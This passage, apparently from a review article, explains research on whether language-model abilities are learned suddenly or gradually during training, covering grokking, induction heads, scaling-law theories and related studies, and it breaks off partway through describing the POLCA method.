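Even when behaviour really does change abruptly, the learning behind it could still be gradual. The clearest example is a phenomenon called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers from 0 to 112, with sums that wrap around after 112 like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 is 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

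The model soon got every training pair right but most unseen pairs wrong, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 updates, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose rapidly to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking, and it occurred with all five seeds tested.

By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished model adds. It represents each number as a rotation. At a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes *ka*/113 of a full turn. Rotations add up, and a full turn leads back to the start, which is the wrap-around that the task requires. The model's score for a possible answer *c* is approximately a weighted sum, over several values of *k*, of

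cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Each term is 1 when *c* is the right answer. A single frequency would not separate the right answer well from all the wrong ones. At *k* = 14, for instance, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998. But the model uses five frequencies, and at *k* = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.99. When the researchers deleted the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Deleting all the other frequencies improved performance slightly.

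This let them track the rotation method before it showed in the model's answers, using two losses they call progress measures. The restricted loss measures how well the model does with only the five frequencies, so it falls as the rotation method improves. The excluded loss measures how well the model does without those frequencies, and so how much it can still do from memory.

The measures divide training into three periods. For the first 1,400 updates, the model memorised the training pairs. Between updates 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built up the rotation method, but it still got the training pairs right and most other pairs wrong. After that, weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight a little at each update, removed what was left of the memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped during this final period, when the general method was already in place.

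Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual rather than sudden. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) also reports a smooth move from memorising to generalising, with partly overlapping periods, for a broader family of operations in which two elements combine to give a third.

For thousands of updates, these models had part of a memorised solution and part of a general one. This counts against the idea that a model either has a rule completely or lacks it completely at every moment of training. It is less of a problem for Saphra's premise, which allows for intermediate cases as long as few are stable. The mixture did not last, and the finished model had a single method that worked for nearly every pair.

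Progress measures are limited in practice because researchers usually have to understand the finished mechanism before they can define a measure and apply it to earlier checkpoints, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Nanda and colleagues could track the five frequencies only because they already knew which ones the model would end up using. The review adds that researchers have demonstrated the approach most completely on grokking. Nobody has a comparable description of how BERT distinguishes "themselves" from "himself".

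### Quiet features

Grokking depends on repeating a small set of examples many times, which makes it a poor model of how large language models learn. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this repetition by using each training example only once. They trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition and finding routes through a network. On six of the ten, the loss stayed nearly flat or fell slowly over a wide range of training computation and then dropped sharply. It also dropped suddenly within individual runs. The researchers measured loss, a continuous metric, on new examples, so neither right-or-wrong scoring nor memorisation can explain the drop.

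To see what was happening during the flat period, Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity. In binary addition, one such piece is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a sum is too big for its own. The probes could detect the carry, at least in the early columns, well before the loss dropped. Naidu and colleagues call such features "quiet" because the model acquires them without visibly improving its output, and they call features that form during or after the drop "loud".

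They suggest that the tasks are all-or-nothing, so learning some of the necessary parts does not help until the model has learned the rest. In binary addition, for example, each digit of the answer depends on three bits, the two digits in that column and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A model that knows the carry but not both digits can do no better than chance. It could therefore get steadily better at working out carries while its loss stayed the same.

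Naidu and colleagues also tested whether the models use these features by deleting the direction that a probe had found in the internal activity. For 16-bit addition, deleting the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to about 0.03, while deleting a random direction made almost no difference. Deleting another quiet feature, one of the input digits needed for the next column, had no effect on 16-bit addition, so a probe can find information that a model has but does not need. For 32-bit addition, deleting that feature raised the loss to 0.79.

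The deletion tests for addition used models that had already made the breakthrough and had almost no loss. The tests therefore show that a successful model relies on the carry, but not that the carry feature from the flat period led to the success. Many quiet features faded after the drop. Naidu and colleagues think the models may have switched to a different representation, though they did not investigate this. If so, the loss may have dropped because the models replaced what they had been building instead of finishing it.

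The flat period also depended on how hard the problem was. When the task was to find the run of numbers with the largest sum, training had no separate slow and fast phases for lists of eight numbers, but both phases appeared as the lists got longer. The same kind of skill can therefore look gradual or sudden depending on how much a model has to get right before its performance improves.

### When the output lags behind

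A language model can also contain information before it can express it. The model's last stage, the readout, turns its internal activity into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model has to learn this step too. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the readout in Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints.

In one of their examples, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters had to continue "The keys to the cabinet". After 1,000 training steps, it gave "is" a higher score than "are". When the researchers passed the same internal activity through the readout from the end of training, "are" scored higher. Across many such sentences, this swap raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. But accuracy fell to 56.6% when they rotated the final readout to line up with the early one as closely as possible, so the swap alone does not show that the early readout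 was limiting the model's accuracy.

The probes are better evidence. By step 512 in a larger Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, a probe could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's own choice between the two verb forms was still at chance. Probes given only the words of the prompt were also near chance, so the model had computed something not obvious from the words themselves. Pythia's readout then reorganised rapidly between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training.

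He and colleagues also changed the speed of the readout directly by training small models, with 31 million parameters, that differed only in the readout's learning rate. A faster readout developed earlier, and the gap between what a probe could detect and what the model could express closed sooner. The final losses were almost the same. Each setting had only one run, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that a training setting can change when an ability appears while having little effect on the finished model.

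In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) found a similar delay in small networks learning clock arithmetic. In 20 runs, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%. They also fitted a new readout to the network's internal activity, using only the training pairs, and it reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own readout did. They used fixed-length updates, which keep changing the weights even when the loss is flat, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary training.

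A continuous metric does not remove this problem, because probabilities pass through the readout just as right-or-wrong answers do. He and colleagues warn that the problem could affect many of the dates researchers have given for early breakthroughs, including those in the BERT study and in work on induction heads, the attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence.

In the BERT study, the attachment score is computed directly from the attention weights, while BLiMP accuracy also depends on the readout. Part of the delay between the structure onset and the capabilities onset could therefore be the readout catching up. Probing the BERT checkpoints between the two onsets could test this. A slow readout is much less likely to explain the suppression results, because the suppressed models were still behind on grammar after 300,000 steps. In Pythia, the readout had caught up on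 several tasks early in training.

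## Why gradual weight updates can produce sudden learning

Gradient descent changes every weight in small steps, so a sudden gain has to come from the way weights combine. Suppose an output depends on the product of two weights that both start at 0.01. Raising one weight to 1 brings the product only to 0.01, while raising both to 1 brings it to 1. While both weights are tiny, changing either one hardly affects the output, so gradient descent moves both slowly at first.

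### Two weights that must grow together

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) solves this problem exactly for a very simple network. The network learns which properties go with which things, so that given "canary", for example, it should output "can move" and "can fly". It multiplies its input by one layer of weights, then by a second, and does nothing else. A single layer could compute the same functions, but it would learn them differently.

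In training data about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one pattern separates animals from plants, another separates the bird from the fish, and a third separates the tree from the flower. Each pattern has a strength *s*, which measures how much of the data it explains. The animal–plant pattern is stronger than the other two because it covers all four items rather than two.

For each pattern, the network has in effect one weight in the first layer, *a*, and one in the second, *b*. Their product *u* = *ab* is how strongly the network has learned the pattern so far, and learning is complete when *u* reaches *s*. Gradient descent changes the two weights at these rates, where τ is a constant that sets the overall speed:

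rate of change of *a* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)/τ

rate of change of *b* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)/τ

Each weight grows in proportion to the other. If they start out equal, they stay equal, and the learned strength changes like this:

rate of change of *u* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)/τ

Near the start, *u* is tiny, so the rate is too, and the curve is almost flat. Halfway up, *u* and *s* − *u* are both large and the curve rises fast. Near the end, *s* − *u* is tiny and the curve levels off. Starting from a strength *u*₀, the network reaches half of *s* at

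*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln((*s* − *u*₀)/*u*₀)

Saxe and colleagues used a starting strength of 0.0001 in their simulations. With that value, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 2 at 2.48τ and half of a pattern of strength 1 at 4.61τ. The table shows how much of each pattern the network has learned over time, with a single-layer network for comparison.

| Time, in units of τ | Two layers, *s* = 2 | Two layers, *s* = 1 | One layer, either pattern |
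|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 3 | 89% | 4% | 95% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 23% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 69% | 99% |
| 6 | 100% | 94% | 99.8% |

The single layer learns both patterns at the same pace, fastest at the beginning. The two-layer network nearly finishes learning the strong pattern before it makes much progress on the weak one.

Smaller starting weights delay the learning of the weaker pattern without making it faster. The pattern takes about 2.2τ to go from 10% to 90% learned, however small its starting strength. If *u*₀ were a trillionth instead of 0.0001, the halfway point would move from 4.6τ to 13.8τ, but the rise would still take 2.2τ. It would look steeper on a plot of the whole run because the run would be longer. Saxe and colleagues say that the transition can be arbitrarily sharp if the starting weights are small enough, which is true only relative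 to the length of the wait.

The theory predicts that networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones, because the broad ones are stronger. It also predicts temporary mistakes. Partway through training, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly goes up, because it has learned that the salmon is an animal and the other animal in the data flies. The prediction falls again once the network separates birds from fish. An older, nonlinear network that Saxe and colleagues use for comparison also separated animals from plants first.

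The exact solution holds only when the learning steps are small, the inputs are roughly uncorrelated, and the starting weights are small and about equal in the two layers. It does not cover a network that already has substantial knowledge. This limits how well it applies to language models, which have learned a great deal about text by the time they acquire most of the abilities in this debate.

Even where the theory applies, it explains only why learning is abrupt over training time. The learned concepts are still graded. For example, a sparrow sits further along the bird–fish axis than a penguin, so it counts as a more typical bird. The theory also doesn't explain why some runs would succeed and others fail, because in it every run eventually learns every pattern. The timing should also vary little between seeds, because it depends on the logarithm of the starting strength. Making that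 strength ten times smaller delays the weaker pattern by only 1.15τ.

### Attention that depends on another part

A transformer also has to learn which words to attend to. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified network that reads *T* tokens, of which only the last matters for the answer. The network initially spreads its attention evenly, so the last token makes up only 1/*T* of what the later weights receive, and those weights learn slowly. Attention has no learning signal at first, because attending to the last token doesn't reduce the loss until the later weights can use it. As those weights improve, the network learns to attend more to the last token. This gives the weights a clearer signal, so the two speed each other up. The paper compares this loop to the one in deep linear networks.

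The equations predict a plateau roughly proportional to the length of the input. In a standard two-layer transformer, the plateau grew a little more slowly than that, by about 74% each time the input length doubled. Repeating the relevant token within the input shortened the plateau. Making the input ten times as long, with ten times as many copies of that token, would leave the plateau unchanged.

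Sometimes the missing part is another attention head. The best-known case is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in the models of that time. Suppose a passage has already mentioned the Dursleys, a name that the model reads as "D", "urs" and "leys". When "urs" comes up again, two heads work together to predict "leys":

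1. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token into the token after it, so the earlier "leys" carries a mark that it followed "urs".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, looks for a token that followed "urs", finds "leys" and raises its probability.

The induction head cannot work without the marks, and they don't serve this purpose until a later head reads them.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as a model reads more of a text, by comparing the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens. The difference was less than 0.15 before the models had seen about 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same period, and even the overall loss curve showed a bump.

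The errors models made afterwards also suggest an induction rule. On the first page of *Harry Potter*, they became better at finishing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

A one-layer model cannot chain two heads, and it never made the sudden gain. To test the link, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could combine information about a token with information about the token before it, which removes the need for the first head. With this change, one-layer models made the gain too, and deeper models made it earlier. This fits the idea that the delay came from having to learn two parts together.

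In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this experiment on the largest models, and some of their analyses of those models used only 15 points in training. They point out that the models might have learned at this stage to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other improvements at the same time without one causing the other.

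### Random timing and the search for a pattern

Saxe's theory predicts similar timing in every run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that timing varied between runs of Pythia models. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size, and tested each ability with a single prompt. The models had to finish a repeated list of numbers, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or work out whether "John" or "Mary" should come next. The researchers counted a model as having an ability once it gave the correct token the highest probability.

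At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned to finish the repeated list, but at smaller sizes, models trained from some seeds never did. The successful models learned it at very different points in training, and larger ones learned it earlier on average.

The change was also abrupt on a continuous metric, the probability of the correct token. In one model with 410 million parameters, this probability stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6, according to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the research. The rise happened between two neighbouring checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so it took at most 0.7% of training.

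To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through the last checkpoint before the jump and the first one after it. They then replaced the attention patterns of selected heads in the earlier model with those from the later one, without changing the earlier model's weights. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the gain. For the repeated list, two heads were enough. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model had to copy, much like the pair of heads that performs induction.

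So the earlier model could already use the right attention patterns but could not yet produce them. However, the researchers picked the 16 heads because each one raised the probability of the correct answer on that same prompt, so some gain was guaranteed. The comparison also goes back only one checkpoint, so the model may have needed other parts earlier in training.

Baherwani and colleagues also used single prompts because different prompts for the same ability began to work at different times. They compared the heads that mattered for different copying prompts in seven models that could handle all of them. The sets of heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance. They suggest that a model may learn how to copy all at once but learn when to copy at different times for different inputs. If so, saying that a model "can copy" is too coarse for the part of training when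 it will copy one list and fail on another.

Some attention heads also develop at similar times across training runs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked heads in the smallest Pythia model that link an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as "bank" to "river" in "river bank". This ability developed very similarly across seeds. The only difference was the location of the most important head, which was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

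### Why some patterns are hard to find

To see what makes a pattern hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks where they knew the correct attention pattern. In one task, the input is 16 random bits and each output bit depends on three of them. The output is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. As with each digit of a binary sum, knowing only two of the three bits is no better than guessing, so a head that attends to only some of them doesn't lower the loss.

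The loss fell in sudden drops as the model learned one output bit at a time. The order depended on the random seed. One drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, happened as two attention heads focused on the right input bits.

There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight. With eight relevant bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct bits, the model learned the task in under 1,000 steps. So the difficulty was in finding the bits, since the model combined them easily once its attention was directed to them.

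*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* describes learning in these tasks as a search through possible patterns, with each head as a lottery ticket. More heads helped, and a model with 128 minimal heads could still solve the three-bit task even though its total width was no greater than before. Such a search would explain why larger language models acquire these abilities earlier and in more of their runs. It would also explain the random timing, since the starting weights determine how close any head is to a useful pattern. But the evidence comes from artificial tasks in which the relevant positions are fixed. In language, the positions a head should attend to depend on the words, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that induction heads may behave differently.

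### When separate facts link up

An ability can also depend on a large number of facts. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall". A grammar fixed the order of the parts of speech. A second set of rules divided the entities and properties into ten classes and allowed only some combinations, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. The model received fresh sentences at every step, and it also had to unscramble sentences and build new ones from given words.

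Learning went through three phases:

1. Within about 100 updates, the model began to produce grammatical sentences.
2. At around 1,000 updates, it learned which subjects, verbs and objects can go together. Its accuracy on this went from almost zero to perfect. Soon afterwards, it improved suddenly at unscrambling and at building sentences.
3. After roughly 10,000 updates, it began to learn which descriptions fit which entities. Accuracy rose from about 15% to between 30% and 35%.

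The third phase was much less sudden than the second. Accuracy grew with the logarithm of training time, so each further gain of the same size took several times as many updates as the one before. Lubana and colleagues estimate that a model relying only on pairs it had seen could have reached at most 20% accuracy by the start of this phase. They conclude that their model had begun to generalise to new pairs.

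Their explanation uses percolation theory, which studies how scattered links join into a network. Each entity and each property is a dot, and a line connects two dots if the training text has combined them. If "man" has appeared with "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" only with "walk", then a path leads from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic". A model that follows this path could infer that a lawyer can be stoic.

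With few lines, the dots form many small clusters and most such inferences are impossible. Large clusters start to form when the number of lines reaches about the square root of (entities × properties). For a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible lines. Around that point, one more line can join two sizeable clusters and make many inferences possible at once, even though the facts arrive at a steady rate.

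The theory also predicts that reaching the threshold takes twice as many lines when there are four times as many properties. When Lubana and colleagues increased the number of descriptive properties, the third phase began later, while the learning of subjects, verbs and objects hardly changed. They report that the percolation model predicts the size of the delay.

The theory describes the training data, though, and assumes that the network will infer new pairs from connected ones. Its threshold also looks too low. About 400 lines is a quarter of one per cent of the possible pairs in a class, and the researchers' own estimates imply that the model had seen far more than that before it began to generalise. A shift in the predicted direction supports the general idea more than the exact formula.

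### Stages in the shape of the loss

All the studies so far started from an ability or rule that the researchers had chosen. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) looks for stages in training without first choosing an ability or rule. It examines how the loss changes when the weights move slightly, especially how many directions of movement leave the loss the same.

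The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the region of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed increase in loss, ε, gets smaller. The region's volume shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ. Suppose there are two weights, and changing them by *a* and *b* raises the loss by *a*² + *b*². The region is then a disc, and halving ε halves its area, so λ is 1. If the loss rises by only *a*², the second weight has no effect and the region is a strip. Halving ε then shrinks its area only by a factor of √2, so λ is ½. A higher coefficient therefore means, roughly, that more of the weights have to be set precisely. Researchers estimate it by randomly nudging a checkpoint's weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

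They calculated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters, and divided training at the points where it stopped rising or falling. In the resulting stages, the model learned

- which token tends to follow which,
- longer common phrases,
- heads that attend to the previous token,
- and finally induction heads.

Many of these boundaries were not visible in the loss curve. The first head began to form before the second, which is consistent with the two-part account of induction.

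Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics behind the coefficient, also offers a reason for sudden change. After *n* training examples, an ideal statistical learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

*n* × loss + λ ln *n*

As an invented example, suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and a coefficient of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.4 and a coefficient of 100. The simple solution is more probable until about 8,100 examples, when the complex one overtakes it. The switch is sharp. The odds are more than 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 8,040 examples, and more than 100 to 1 against it at 8,160. The solutions themselves stay the same, but with more data the complex solution's lower loss outweighs its extra complexity.

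However, an ideal learner considers every setting of the weights at once, while gradient descent follows a single path and may stay near the simple solution long after a better one exists. The theory also defines the coefficient at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. The researchers call their evidence for a link between the coefficient and development preliminary. The coefficient unexpectedly fell while the previous-token heads were forming. It should rise when a model builds new structure, and the researchers could not explain why it fell.

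Almost any curve with bumps can be divided into stages at the points where it turns. These stages are meaningful because other measures, such as attention to the previous token, changed at around the same points. But even a stage with a clear beginning and end can be slow.

### Are these phase transitions?

There is little evidence from large language models for any of these explanations. Olsson and colleagues included models that were large for 2022, but their evidence for those models was mainly correlational. They argue that the mechanism is probably the same at every size, because their measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones. Baherwani and colleagues have the best causal evidence from models trained on ordinary text, but it covers only elementary skills in models of up to 410 million parameters. At that size, all ten seeds had already learned to finish the repeated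 list. If random timing matters in much larger models, it probably matters for harder abilities, which none of these studies tested.

Many of these researchers borrow the term "phase transition" from physics. When water freezes, a small change in temperature reorganises all the molecules. Physicists track the change with an order parameter, which measures the new structure, such as how regularly the molecules line up. The change is sharp because there are so many molecules, whereas a cluster of a few dozen would freeze over a range of temperatures.

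Percolation is a phase transition in this strict sense, and the change gets sharper as the number of dots grows. The transition is continuous, meaning that the largest cluster starts from almost nothing at the threshold and then grows quickly. This resembles the bend in the third phase of learning the artificial language more than the jump in the second. The switch between solutions in singular learning theory is also a true phase transition, but it applies to the ideal learner.

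For trained language models, "phase transition" is still mostly an analogy. Olsson and colleagues say only that their phase change is "perhaps analogous" to melting ice, and the amount of training text doubled during the change. Lubana and colleagues propose grammatical accuracy as an order parameter for their artificial language, and it helps predict when other tasks will improve. But in physics, the change should also sharpen as the system grows.

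Baherwani and colleagues came closest to such a test with another artificial task. The model is given a row of coloured cells and has to predict the next row, in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. As the rows grew from 4 cells to 256, the learning curve changed from smooth to abrupt, although the rules were of the same kind. With 512 cells, the model learned nothing in 10,000 steps unless the researchers directed its attention to the right cells. Longer rows also meant fewer examples in each batch, which may account for part of the effect. A similar experiment on a language model would vary one quantity, such as the distance between a subject and its verb, and check whether the learning curve steepens steadily as that quantity increases.

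## How a smooth loss curve can contain many sudden gains

A model's overall loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill suddenly, as long as the skills arrive at different times.

Suppose a model has ten equally important skills to learn. The loss on each skill falls from 1 to 0 along an S-shaped curve like the one Saxe and colleagues derived for a single pattern. Each loss takes about nine steps to fall from 0.9 to 0.1, and the midpoints of the curves are at steps 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The table compares the fifth skill, whose midpoint is at step 45, with the average of all ten.

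| Step | Loss on the fifth skill | Average loss on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 70 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Most of the fifth skill's improvement happens between steps 40 and 50. The average falls by 0.10 in those ten steps, just as it does between any other two consecutive rows.

But the average would look almost the same if all ten skills improved at a constant rate from step 0 to step 100. Researchers have to look at smaller groups of predictions to tell the difference.

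For the loss curve to stay smooth, the gains also have to be spread out enough over training. When induction heads formed in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, enough predictions improved at once to leave a bump in the overall loss.

### Skills learned in order of use

Scaling laws have a particular shape as well as being smooth. They are power laws, which means that making a model ten times larger always shrinks the part of the loss that can still be reduced by the same percentage. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation of how discrete skills could produce this shape. They make three assumptions:

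1. Predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which predictions need the quanta follow a power law. The *k*-th most common quantum comes up in proportion to *k*^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

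For the simplest version of the model, suppose that each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and that its loss is *b* before the model learns that quantum and *a* afterwards. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

*a* + (*b* − *a*) × (share of predictions that need a quantum after the *n*-th)

That share is the sum of *k*^−(α+1) over every *k* greater than *n*, divided by a constant. It is roughly proportional to *n*^−α, so the gap between the loss and its floor, *a*, shrinks as a power law. If α is 1, for example, a model lacks the right quantum for 5.8% of predictions when it has 10 quanta, 0.6% when it has 100, and 0.06% when it has 1,000.

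Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A model ten times larger can then learn ten times as many quanta, and the loss gap falls with size at the same exponent, α. The exponent for training time is different because rarer quanta take longer to learn. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the number learned in *S* steps grows as *S*^(1/(α+1)), and the loss gap shrinks as *S*^(−α/(α+1)).

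*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* tests whether many sudden gains can produce a smooth loss curve, using an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. Each input contained 100 random bits and a label for the subtask. The answer depended on whether an odd number of three particular bits were 1, and each subtask used a different set of three. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss across subtasks followed a power law.

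The exponent for training time, however, was about 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29, because rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually predicts the exponent for model size well but underestimates the one for training steps.

Michaud and colleagues built their dataset out of separate subtasks, so the experiment shows only that discrete skills can produce a scaling law. Language may not divide into separate subtasks.

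### What individual tokens show

To find out, they measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens in Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that represent the vocabulary. In the simplest version of their theory, each token's loss is either high or low, so the distribution of losses should have two peaks. The measured distribution had only one, near zero.

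On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but more often it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics to explain the difference. Cystic fibrosis is a monogenic trait because it depends on a single gene, and a token is monogenic if predicting it depends on a single quantum. Most tokens would be polygenic, because predicting them would depend on several quanta that models acquire at different sizes.

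If a token can depend on many quanta, the theory can explain gradual improvement, but it becomes harder to test. A token that needs two quanta should improve in two visible steps, while one that needs fifty would improve so smoothly that its curve would be indistinguishable from that of a token learned gradually. Michaud and colleagues accept this. They describe the idea that everything a model learns is discrete as their riskiest assumption, and say that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

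They then looked for the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted almost perfectly, calculated how a change in each weight would affect the loss on each token, and grouped tokens with similar results. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continued a sequence of numbers.

The theory also predicts how quickly the groups should shrink from largest to smallest. The predicted exponent was −1.08 and the measured one was −1.24, which Michaud and colleagues consider compatible because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But when they ran the same method on their artificial dataset, where the true exponent was −1.4, it returned about −1.1. With an error that large, the method can't do much to confirm the prediction. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also objects that the groups often don't correspond to skills people can interpret,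 and that the theory usually treats skills as independent when some build on others.

### Revisions and larger tests

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) let the quanta depend on one another. In their version, the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to its complexity divided by its demand, the share of examples that require it. Complexity depends on what the model has already learned. For example, computing *x*⁸ from scratch is hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to square three times in a row.

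In one experiment, a network trained on 64 tasks like those in the artificial dataset, each with two relevant bits. The loss on each task collapsed suddenly, usually earlier for the more frequent tasks. The average loss fell more gradually, over a span of training 22.6 times as wide as the median task's.

They also built tasks that need two quanta, to see what a polygenic curve looks like when both parts are known. The network has to compute two hidden bits from the input, and the answer is 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. A network that can compute neither bit can still learn that the answer is 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it can compute one of them, it can get the answer right whenever that bit is 0 but has to guess whenever it is 1, so the loss averages half a bit. On one of these tasks, the loss levelled off near half a bit and then fell sharply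 when the network learned to compute the second bit.

The order of learning depended on the data as well as the tasks. When a simple task and a more complex one built on it appeared about equally often, networks learned the simple one first. When the complex one appeared five times as often, they mostly learned it first, apparently through a shortcut that bypassed the simple task. So even if learning is discrete, the units a model learns may differ from those a person would choose after studying the task.

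Minniti and colleagues then extracted 13 candidate quanta from a small transformer that writes numbers in words. Their method requires every unit to be either used or unused in a given prediction, so it can't show that the transformer's own units work that way. They have not tested their theory on natural language, and they say it is unclear whether the theory extends to complex skills that may develop gradually.

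Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, ran a much larger test on real text. Across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens, they tracked the loss on individual tokens in their original passages. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's losses and treated its midpoint as the time the model learned to predict that token.

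The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law. The drops had similar shapes once the researchers lined up their midpoints. By combining the learning times with one average drop, they reconstructed how fast the overall loss fell with more training time, more data or a larger model. They then adjusted the training mixture to favour passages whose tokens the model was about to learn, and the loss fell 11% faster.

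This is good evidence that models learn different tokens at different times. The loss on each token also dropped at similar times in runs with different seeds, so the drops are probably not just noise. The evidence for sudden learning is weaker. An S-shaped curve can also be fitted to a slow decline, and the reconstruction would still work if the typical drop were wide, as long as most tokens' drops were similarly wide. Wang and colleagues describe the curve as a simple way to extract a token's main learning event from noisy data, and don't claim that it is exact. It captures only that event, so it may miss the smaller improvements that make a token polygenic.

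Another theory yields a power law without assuming discrete skills. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts with two facts about text. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with their distance *n*, roughly as *n*^−β. More preceding text also makes the next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty that further context could remove shrinks as *n*^−γ, where *n* is now the length of the context already seen.

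With *P* tokens of training data, random noise in the measured links is about *P*^−½. A model can therefore use links only up to the distance where *n*^−β equals *P*^−½, which is *n* = *P*^(1/2β). Putting this distance into the second formula gives a loss gap that falls as *P*^(−γ/2β). Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ on short stories and Wikipedia articles, and the predicted exponents closely matched the scaling curves of small transformers trained on the same text.

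Their theory covers only the effect of more data. It has thresholds of a kind, since each distance becomes useful only when there is enough data. But the usable distance grows steadily, and the theory doesn't require a skill to be all or nothing. So the power law alone can't show whether models learn in discrete units.

### Splitting the loss by direction

Polygenic tokens make sudden gains hard to find because a single token's loss can mix several of them. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) try to separate these gains using Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

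The method treats a model's weights as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. Training moves the point, and any movement is a sum of smaller movements in different directions. If acquiring a skill means moving in a particular direction, then the part of a token's loss that changes because of that movement should drop when the model acquires the skill. POLCA has four steps:

1. **Choose the directions.** At regular intervals in training, find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out the directions already chosen. (In mathematical terms, this is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.) Then discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole of training.
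2. **Split up each token's loss.** For each direction, multiply the slope of the token's loss by the distance that the weights moved, and add a small correction for curvature. The running total is the token's projected loss for that direction.
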